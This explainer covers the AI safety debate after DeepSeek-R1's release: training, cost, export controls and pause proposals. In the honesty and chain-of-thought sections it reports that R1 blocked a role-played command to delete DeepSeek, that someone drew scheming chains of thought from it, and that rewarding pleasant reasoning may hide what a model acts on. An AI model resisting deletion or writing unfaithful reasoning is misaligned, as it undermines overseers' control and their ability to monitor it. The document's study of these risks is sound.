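# How the AI safety community responded to DeepSeek-R1

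## What was R1, and what did alignment writers notice in it?

DeepSeek-R1 (R1) is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, a few months earlier. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming and cost far less to use. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run or alter it. The release led people who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm to argue about whether American limits on chip sales to China were working, whether anyone could still slow AI down, and how dangerous it is to give a capable model away.

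### The release and its commentators

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, and High-Flyer funds it. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, the model it then used to build R1. Specialists noticed V3, partly because its reported training cost was under $6 million. Most other people first heard of DeepSeek in the last week of January, when its free chatbot became the most popular app in Apple's US App Store. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase repeated worldwide in coverage such as 404 Media's *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core*.

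On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. The fall wiped out more than $500 billion, the largest one-day loss for any single stock, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. The shares rose 8.8% the next day. Many AI specialists thought the shares should have risen on Monday, since R1 had just shown how much one could do with Nvidia's chips. The journalist Timothy Lee doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall, and some suspected that traders had advance word of President Trump's threat to put tariffs on chips from Taiwan, which he announced late that Monday. Mowshowitz found this unlikely because investors already knew part of the threat and Nvidia's price did not move when Trump announced it.

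Mowshowitz wrote more about R1 than anyone else in the AI safety world. His posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The first of his four posts on R1, *On DeepSeek's r1*, came out on 22 January and went through the technical paper. He wrote the second on the day of the market fall, the third on 29 January, and the fourth on 31 January. The fourth was mostly about the reaction in Washington and at rival companies.

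Several other people shaped the debate. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI until he left in late 2024. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. Lennart Heim studied the governance of computing power at the think tank RAND. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, chaired the International AI Safety Report, which came out the week the market fell. Contributors to LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's message board, argued about all of them.

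### How DeepSeek trained it

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of two models. Both start from V3-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text.

In the R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek gave V3-Base problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding exercises, and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, which DeepSeek scored with simple rules. Mathematics answers earned a reward if the final result was right, and code earned one if it passed prepared tests. Answers earned a separate reward for putting the model's working, called its chain of thought, between two markers, apart from the result.

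The training method, group relative policy optimization, then compares the answers with one another. If a group of G answers has rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose one answer in four is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Comparing answers within the group saves computing power, because older methods need a second large model to estimate how well each answer should score. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to grade R1-Zero's answers because it feared reward hacking, in which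 a model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens (fragments of words) to thousands, and it began rechecking earlier steps, though no rule required this. The chains of thought were also hard to read and mixed languages.

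R1 was the version for users. DeepSeek first trained V3-Base to imitate a few thousand long worked solutions, some of them R1-Zero outputs that human annotators had tidied. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. From the resulting model it collected about 600,000 readable pieces of reasoning that reached the right answer, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other everyday tasks. It then retrained the original V3-Base on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, and this time DeepSeek did use neural networks to score responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

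The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on a test of graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%) and by much more on a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). Mowshowitz judged it "a notch below o1" overall.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. It distilled R1 into six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. These had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, while a model of the same size scored 47.0% after training like R1-Zero's. A developer with little computing power could therefore get much better results by distilling a strong model than by repeating its training.

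OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of copying from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the referees of a journal version of the R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek has not published the training data that would settle the matter.

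### The price

DeepSeek charged about $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much in both cases. Mowshowitz at first accepted the popular figure of 30 times, then cut it to 10 because R1's customers pay for the chain of thought as well as the answer. He relied on R1's own estimate, given when he asked, that the chain of thought made up 60% to 80% of its output. A reader pointed out that OpenAI also bills for o1's reasoning, although it hides that reasoning from the customer, so the original figure of 30 was right.

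The cost of a task still depends on how many tokens each model uses. On PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, R1 matched o1-preview, an early version of o1, at one twenty-first of the cost. R1 cost a little over half as much as o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model.

### Honesty and the hidden curriculum

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and many developers sum up the goal for a chatbot as "helpful, honest and harmless". Mowshowitz noticed that R1's last round of training rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness but not honesty. He expected the omission to cause its own problems. He also thought the two rewarded qualities were unlikely to carry over to situations unlike the training examples, or to survive if models went on to train their successors.

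He read the paper correctly, but the paper is weak evidence about the model. DeepSeek based that round on its procedure for V3, with a similar mix of prompts and preference data. It does not describe the mix, so the graders may well have counted false statements as unhelpful. The rewards for right answers also discourage some errors, but they don't reward honesty itself, because a lucky guess earns full marks and R1-Zero's rules gave no reward for admitting doubt.

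It is equally unclear what "harmless" meant. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a number for only one effect of the safety training, a loss of accuracy. R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below V3's 68.0%, because it refused certain questions. DeepSeek estimates that R1 would have scored above 70% without the safety training, but does not list the questions it refused. Users soon found that DeepSeek's website cut off answers about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, while copies of the model on their own machines often answered freely. However, one user, David Finsterwalder, got many refusals from the distilled versions, so the website's filter probably did not cause all the refusals.

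### A chain of thought in plain view

Mowshowitz also wrote that DeepSeek rewarded the result and the format but left the thinking "fully unconstrained", apart from the check on language. This is accurate for R1-Zero but too strong for the R1 that people were using. In the last round of training, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the entire response, including the chain of thought. It had also discarded messy chains of thought when it assembled the 800,000 examples.

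The difference matters because a chain of thought is useful for oversight only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. A developer who rewards pleasant reasoning may get a model that writes it but acts on something else, and so may miss ugly reasoning that might have been visible without the reward. R1's training included a little of this kind of reward, and in January 2025 nobody had measured its effect.

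Users liked being able to read R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's reasoning, whereas R1 displayed its full chain of thought, and Mowshowitz advised people with a real interest in a question to read the chain and skip the answer. He could see where the model had misread him and write a better prompt. The chain also helped readers tell one kind of failure from another. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gave R1 a version of the two gatekeepers riddle in which both are honest, and R1 answered the usual version, in which one lies. The answer looked like mindless pattern-matching, but the chain of thought included a remark that the puzzle differed from the familiar one and a guess that the user had got it wrong. Alex Mallen, another researcher, thought the guess was reasonable. The chain was less flattering on a game theory problem, where Mowshowitz watched R1 work through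 trial and error, switch briefly into Chinese, and end with an open guess.

DeepSeek's researchers were proudest of what they called an "aha moment", a point in training at which R1-Zero broke off a solution and started to re-examine it. Mowshowitz was unimpressed. He argued that human writing is full of people checking their work, so a model trained on it and rewarded for right answers will start checking too. Human writing also contains a lot of deception, which often works, so he thought anyone surprised when a model deceives without instruction was making the same mistake as those who marvel at the aha moment.

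The early evidence for this was anecdotal. A user called Sauers had R1 play a computer terminal and typed a command to delete DeepSeek. R1 blocked the command and, when asked, explained that the story would die if the user stopped playing. This was role-play, and Mowshowitz said he was "only slightly more worried than before". By the end of the month, Janus, a pseudonymous explorer of model behaviour, had drawn out chains of thought from R1, some of which Mowshowitz described as scheming and paranoid. That did not surprise him either, given the training. Janus goes looking for strange behaviour, so these chains are little evidence of how often R1 reasoned this way.

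### A loop with few people in it

Arthur B., a commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, saw the R1 recipe as a loop of self-improvement, in which a better model writes better reasoning that is then used to train a still better model. He expected mathematics and coding to advance faster than other fields because their answers are easy to check, and he saw little matching progress on alignment. Mowshowitz agreed and added that the loop has no natural place for a person to step in, so putting people back in would disrupt it badly, and developers would have to give up a lot for the safer version.

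The pseudonymous DeepSeek enthusiast Teortaxes wanted to go further and have one copy of the model set tasks for another to solve. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, asked what would happen to safety with humans outside the training loop, and whether there was any plan for alignment or any argument that faithful chains of thought would make it easy. Teortaxes proposed rewarding both copies for being "very nice", said things would mostly go smoothly after that, and then conceded that it might be harder. Mowshowitz laughed at the suggestion and thought that getting both copies to be nice would not be enough, even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

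There was less of a loop in January 2025 than the talk implied. Mowshowitz wrote that R1 was "evaluating itself", but fixed rules marked R1-Zero's answers, and V3 judged only some of the later examples. People tidied the starter set and decided when each stage should end. Some model output did go back into training, including R1-Zero solutions in the starter set and reasoning from a half-finished R1 that DeepSeek later used to retrain V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes its comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning by saying that going beyond present limits may still require stronger base models and more computing power. R1's thinking struck Mowshowitz as that of an ordinary person with a great deal of information and speed, which he took as a tentative sign that more computing power alone would not take the method very far. However, the worry about humans losing their role in training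 does not depend on the speed of the loop, and R1-Zero had gained 55 percentage points on a hard test without any human examples of how to reason.

### Did DeepSeek have any safety researchers?

Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly asked this question in the week of the market fall, and also asked what Liang thought about AI safety. Nobody in the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced could name a safety researcher at DeepSeek. Another commentator, Prakesh, reported having to explain to a former DeepSeek intern what an "AI doomer" was.

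The best answer came from a user called Sarah, who pointed out that DeepSeek had signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Scott Singer (2025) describes them in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, under the auspices of a think tank that belongs to China's industry ministry. They promised to attack their own models to find severe dangers, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for safety. Much of the wording resembles the pledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had made at a summit in Seoul that May. But the Seoul pledges centre on red lines, meaning that a company says in advance which risks it would not accept and what it would do on reaching them. The Chinese text puts more weight on data security and includes a line on safety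 in open-source projects, which is where DeepSeek was strongest.

Singer saw the beginnings of an international industry consensus, one that carried particular weight in China because a ministry backed it. Mowshowitz called DeepSeek's signature the first positive sign about the company and safety, "however small". The document is not legally binding, and he thought even full compliance would fall far short of what was needed. The R1 paper, published a month after DeepSeek signed, has no section on safety testing. McAleer suggested that the company write a formal plan for handling dangerous capabilities if it meant to keep scaling up its reasoning models, and offered to help.

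## Did R1 strengthen or weaken the case for chip export controls?

US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. People who thought R1 showed the controls had failed usually contrasted the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported spending to train V3, the model R1 was built on, with the billions American companies were spending on chips.

### The $5.6 million figure

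DeepSeek's paper on V3 reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. It assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek says it used, the training would take about eight weeks.

The figure covers the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. The researcher Nathan Lambert added this caveat to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* after Teortaxes pointed it out. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The figure doesn't cover the step from V3 to R1 either.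 Mowshowitz accepted an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude that this step cost $2 million to $3 million, but DeepSeek later put it at $294,000.

DeepSeek's chip-hour count for V3 is believable for what it measures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and gets a similar figure, about 2.5 million chip-hours.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that V3's low training cost was unsurprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. The best American models were most of a year old by then, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than those models, which should have halved the cost again. Using the fourfold figure, a cost about eight times lower was therefore on trend.

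For example, if an American company spent $40 million on a model, an equally good model should cost $10 million a year later, and one that is worse by a factor of two should cost $5 million. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he thought better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's", but he would not give the exact number.

Other estimates support his rate. Lennart Heim and Ashley Lin of RAND wrote in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, while better hardware doubles performance per dollar every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of training by a factor of four each year.

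A comparison with Meta fits Amodei's argument less well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Meta had released it five months before V3, and at Amodei's rate of cost decline, five months should cut the cost by less than half. DeepSeek was therefore well ahead of at least one rich American company in efficiency, even if it was not ahead of Anthropic.

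### Why cheaper AI can make chips more valuable

When training costs fall by three quarters, a company can spend less on the same model or the same amount on a better one. Amodei expected companies to choose the better model because more intelligence is worth so much to them. The company with $40 million in the example above could now train a model that would have cost $160 million a year earlier.

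Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that greater efficiency has two effects. The "access effect" lets smaller companies reach a given level of ability, and the "performance effect" lets companies with large stocks of chips go further. They thought Americans should be glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made the commercial version of this argument by citing the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. Patel and colleagues reported that demand created by the new models was already affecting the price of H100s and H200s. Mowshowitz agreed that demand would rise, but said that someone who thought AI was near its limits and had a fixed set of uses could reasonably conclude the opposite.

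Reasoning models add to the demand for chips because they need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. According to Heim and Huang, AI companies were already using 60–80% of their computing power to run models before reasoning models became common. Brundage, in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, thought the computing power needed to run models was probably why DeepSeek had trouble serving its millions of new users. He told ChinaTalk that even if anyone could copy the best possible model, a country would still want enough chips to run it on many problems at once, just as it would rather have many Einsteins than one.

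### Had the controls had time to work?

The first controls, in October 2022, had a serious flaw because they banned only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia kept the processing power and slowed the connections to make two legal chips, the A800 and the H800. It made the A800 by blowing tiny electrical fuses on finished A100s, according to a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023.

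DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Chinese companies could buy legally for a year. Heim and Huang concluded that it was too early to call the controls a failure, because Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the rules were tightened. The main difficulty would come when the companies needed to replace or expand those data centres. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also expected DeepSeek to find the next generations of chips harder to get.

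DeepSeek's founder, Liang, gave these arguments some support. He had said that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. He also estimated that Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and their use of data each lagged by a factor of two.

A Chinese company had come close to the best American models using chips that the rules had failed to stop. This is compatible both with the controls working later and with chips continuing to get past them, so R1 was not necessarily evidence for the controls.

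### Would controls give America a lasting lead?

Amodei wanted export controls to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, a larger goal than slowing DeepSeek. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China had them too, he argued, both countries would have what he called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", and China might take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and their temporary lead might become durable because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei added that he wanted people everywhere to share in the medical and economic benefits.

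Mowshowitz supported the controls and wanted the government to enforce them. But he thought Amodei was calling for America to race towards self-improving AI, and he found this "deeply disappointing" from the head of a company founded to make AI safer. He also questioned the choice between one power and two, because several American companies might compete with one another as well as with China, and governments might not control any of them. He was wary even of his own side's reasoning, and wrote that people should be suspicious when someone responds to new events by saying that an old policy is needed "now more than ever", especially if the policy now looks less likely to work.

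Brundage wanted tighter controls too, but he did not think they could secure an American monopoly. He argued that advanced AI requires only computing power, data, and dozens to hundreds of very good researchers and engineers. At OpenAI he had watched competitors match each advance within months or at most a few years, often much more cheaply. Export controls can reduce China's computing power, he reasoned, but China already has the people and will make more of its own chips. Even if AI that improves itself gave the United States much better models, second place would still bring China great military and economic power. He accepted the comparison with Sputnik in the limited sense that the satellite showed a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried, not that the Soviet Union was ahead overall. He concluded that the United States would also have to cooperate with China on some dangers.

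The disagreement is about how much a temporary lead matters. Amodei's case for controls is strongest if a lead of a few months can become permanent. Brundage thinks the controls are still useful, but that a government relying on them alone will be unprepared for capable Chinese AI.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have sped up China's progress. American companies could solve problems by buying more chips, so they had less reason to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers couldn't do this, so they found more efficient methods, which China will still have once it can make its own advanced chips. Broad controls also cost American companies sales. Brookings also pointed to a thriving black market and to a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies use chips in other countries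 over the internet.

There is good evidence that scarcity shaped DeepSeek's work. Many of V3's techniques are especially useful on chips with slow connections, and the H800 differs from the H100 in having slower connections. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) agreed that controls of this kind can push a rival to innovate in ways that erode America's advantage.

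Brundage granted that the controls had made DeepSeek more efficient. But he asked why, if fewer chips are better, the United States does not take chips away from its own companies. Lin and Heim added that scarcity limits the number of experiments a company can run. DeepSeek may have needed a lot of computing power to learn how to save it. Its parent fund bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before there were any controls. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them to much larger stocks of chips.

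Amodei instead replied that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. This is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaints about the embargo, and it does not help the case for controls much, since it implies that they had done little so far. Brundage's answer is better. Brookings showed that the controls had a side effect, but not that it outweighed the loss of chips.

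The policy writer Dean Ball called himself a sceptic of the controls, but in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, Ball (2025) denied that R1 showed them failing. He argued that the methods behind reasoning models are lines of code, and no export rule can stop a good researcher from discovering them. In his view, the controls could never have kept one Chinese company from reaching a given test score. They could only make it harder for China to run AI for millions or billions of people, which he expected to bring most of the economic and military benefit. He worried, however, that President Biden's last set of chip rules, which covered most of the world, would drive other countries towards Chinese hardware.

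### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

A rumour spread in January 2025 that DeepSeek secretly owned 50,000 H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. Amodei repeated it in interviews and then corrected himself. The reporting behind the number was about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and two weaker versions for China. The estimates below come from SemiAnalysis, as CSIS reports them.

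| Chip | Estimated number | Legal position in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (older generation) | 10,000 | Legal until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal in January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal |

These figures come from anonymous industry sources. If they are right, a fifth of the Hopper chips were contraband and three fifths were of a type that Nvidia could still sell. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the rules, and the University of Virginia researchers found no technical evidence of a violation. They calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s, but warned that nobody can reliably tell from a finished model which chips were used to train it.

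Amodei took DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise the company would have owned only H100s. He also thought smuggling could not grow to the scale that mattered, because a buyer can hide a purchase of 50,000 chips, which cost about $1 billion, but would find it hard to hide a $10 billion purchase. He was more worried about the H20, which is much slower than the H100 for training but good at running finished models. He, Heim and Lin all wanted the government to ban its export.

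### Learning from American models

A company can also make up for a chip shortage by distilling a rival's model, which gives it some of the benefit of the rival's computing power. In late January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in breach of OpenAI's terms of service, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Ball found the accusation plausible because V3 often claimed to be an OpenAI model. That is weak evidence, since the web is full of ChatGPT text that any developer might collect by accident. The University of Virginia researchers also thought distillation likely, mainly because it is easy and saves a lot of money. DeepSeek's later denial covered the reasoning examples used for R1, which leaves open what data V3 was trained on.

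The suspicion returned in May 2025 with an update called R1-0528, whose writing reminded some users of Google's Gemini. Even Teortaxes, who usually defends DeepSeek, thought it was well founded. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training, and cited this as a further reason for chip controls.

Mowshowitz wrote in *DeepSeek r1 0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that a company relying on distillation might release models only four to eight months behind the best and still be more than a year away from being able to push the frontier itself. If a company can gain ability from other companies' models in this way, a shortage of chips will hold back its models less than supporters of export controls hoped.

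### What has happened since

R1-0528, an update to R1, was an early test of whether R1 had begun a period of rapid Chinese progress. Hardly anyone noticed its release, and Nvidia's shares rose about 4%. The research group Epoch AI found that it scored 66% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, up from 53% for the original R1 but well below the 84% of OpenAI's newer model o3. This fits Amodei's claim that R1 had arrived at an unusual moment, when reasoning training was so new that spending a little money on it produced large gains. But it was not a strong test, because DeepSeek had described the release as a minor upgrade.

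The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. Fist called this overdue. He said that more than a million H20s had been shipped to China legally the previous year and about 100,000 banned chips had been smuggled in, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025). The administration reversed itself three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The head of the export control office pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

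In January 2025, Brundage feared that Nvidia would use DeepSeek's success to argue for looser rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did argue that China's progress was a reason to sell China more chips, but this alone does not show why Trump changed course.

The government tightened the controls on 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to treat remote use of powerful chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large numbers of restricted chips abroad, and existing customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one or lose access. Brookings had described this gap in the rules on remote access in the week after R1's release, almost two years before the government closed it.

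Smuggling seems to have been larger than Amodei thought possible. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the consultancy's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them, worth about $20 billion at the price Amodei used. The total may include chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. But if even half were contraband, buyers hid about $10 billion worth of chips, the amount Amodei had thought would be difficult to hide.

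The evidence better supports Amodei's prediction that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that this site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Some of Huawei's earlier supply also came from outside China. The Institute for Progress says that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits.

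Huawei's chips have still become useful. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had done very little with them. By December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This success is in running models, which Ball and Heim had expected the controls to restrict most.

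As supporters of export controls predicted, China has much less computing power than the United States, yet its best open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation could each partly explain why the models are so close, but the rule on renting is too new for anyone to tell how much China depended on rented chips.

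## Did R1 weaken the case for pausing or slowing AI?

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training more capable AI systems. R1 gave opponents of a pause new arguments. One was that if a small Chinese team could nearly match OpenAI, an American pause would give China the lead within months. A worldwide pause would avoid this, but it would have to bind every group that could do what DeepSeek did, and after R1, there seemed to be more such groups than most people had thought.

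The economist John Horton wrote that plans for steering AI had to account for a Chinese company of perhaps 100 employees giving away a state-of-the-art model. The writer Patrick McKenzie reasoned that if a good model takes about 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could start planning one immediately. Mowshowitz thought these headcounts were misleading because a company needs the right engineers, and Meta had spent vastly more for a worse result. He thought at least 9,900 of McKenzie's ten thousand companies should not try. That could still leave a hundred companies, but a treaty binds governments, so the number of countries involved matters more than the number of companies.

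David Sacks used R1 to defend the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without asking whether China would do the same, and added that China obviously would not. But Trump revoked the order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can only justify the decision in hindsight. The order mainly required AI developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, and it had not stopped anyone from training a model. China also had its own rules, though Helen Toner, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, noted that they were much stricter for products open to the public than for open-weight models.

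Mowshowitz complained that people confuse any regulation of AI with a pause. He had asked whether the Chinese government would let DeepSeek keep releasing the weights of ever more capable models, and a critic answered as if Mowshowitz had proposed a pause. A reporting rule places little burden on a company even if its rivals have no such rule, so a close race is a much better argument against a one-sided halt than against the order that Sacks was attacking.

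### Plans that depend on an American lead

Dan Hendrycks wrote that China had roughly caught up and that "any AI strategy that depends on a lasting U.S. lead is fragile". Mowshowitz disputed the first claim because R1 was not as good as o1 and OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3. He agreed that such a strategy was fragile, and thought it even more so if it included no way of keeping the lead.

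*The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay posted to LessWrong and the EA Forum on 28 January 2025, gave a rough guess that China was three to twelve months behind the United States. The accepted view had been about two years. The essay also assumed that China would be able to steal American models, because nobody could secure them in time.

Hendrycks's warning is a problem for two opposing plans. Amodei wanted a lasting American lead for military reasons. Others hoped America could get well ahead and then use some of its lead to slow down and make its systems safe. If the lead is only three months, America would have little time to do that.

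Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, thought America's short lead was a reason to stop. He argued in The Spectator that other countries will copy any American advance within months unless governments restrict the most powerful research. He wanted a global ban on dangerous work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

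### What pause advocates ask for

Leahy's proposal is global, as proposals for a pause typically are. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing a deal with China, and an opponent keeps objecting that America can't stop alone. The activist group PauseAI, which the supporter quotes, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, also writes that no country should stop on its own and fall behind.

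In the supporter's version, each country would monitor the other's data centres. They would agree in advance on the red lines that trigger the pause and the safety methods required to end it. Companies could keep running their existing models, because only the training of new ones would slow. The supporter admits that China might refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat.

This answers the claim that a pause means surrender, but R1 weakens another of the supporter's points, that China has more reason than America to want a pause because China is losing. A country that has nearly caught up has less reason to want a pause, and America now has more reason than before.

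A few people want America to stop first. One commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped* suggested lobbying the American and British governments to shut down their leading AI companies or nationalise them. The commenter hoped China and Russia might then stop too, since their leaders fear technologies that could help rebels, but saw only "a tiny shred of hope" in the plan. R1 is a strong objection to this proposal, because DeepSeek had just shown that it was close behind and could carry on if those companies stopped.

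### Does a close race favour a truce?

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib argue that a closer race should make both countries more willing to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who is nine and a half miles ahead should run, they argue, but two runners who are level should cancel the race if they can.

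Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country, losing costs it 4, and a truce is worth 0. If its chance of winning is p, the value of racing is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4.

If the country has a 95% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.75, more than a truce. If its chance is 50%, racing is worth −1.5. The country should prefer a truce whenever its chance of winning is below 80%. R1 therefore strengthens the case for a truce only if it showed that America's chance was lower than people had believed, and Goldstein and Salib were unsure that China had caught up.

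Goldstein and Salib also considered the objection that the AI race has no finish line and that each extra step ahead may be worth more than the last, especially once AI speeds up its own development. They replied that, in that case, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and a rival can match them. But a little extra effort is also most likely to decide who wins when two competitors are level. Goldstein and Salib accepted that if a truce is impossible, both sides should "run like mad". A close race therefore makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes both sides compete harder until they have one.

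Under their proposed truce, a joint American and Chinese laboratory would develop the world's best AI and give it to both countries at once, so development would not pause. The laboratory would have two chief executives, and the countries would share control and tax revenue equally. Each government would need to know that the other was not hiding a better model. They thought this was feasible because the very best models need large industrial sites that are hard to conceal.

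Brundage wanted less than this. He thought America should keep competing but work with China to measure dangerous AI abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and to share lessons about alignment. He also wanted the two countries to negotiate basic rules for military AI that each could eventually verify, to keep a conflict from escalating by accident.

### Fear of the race itself

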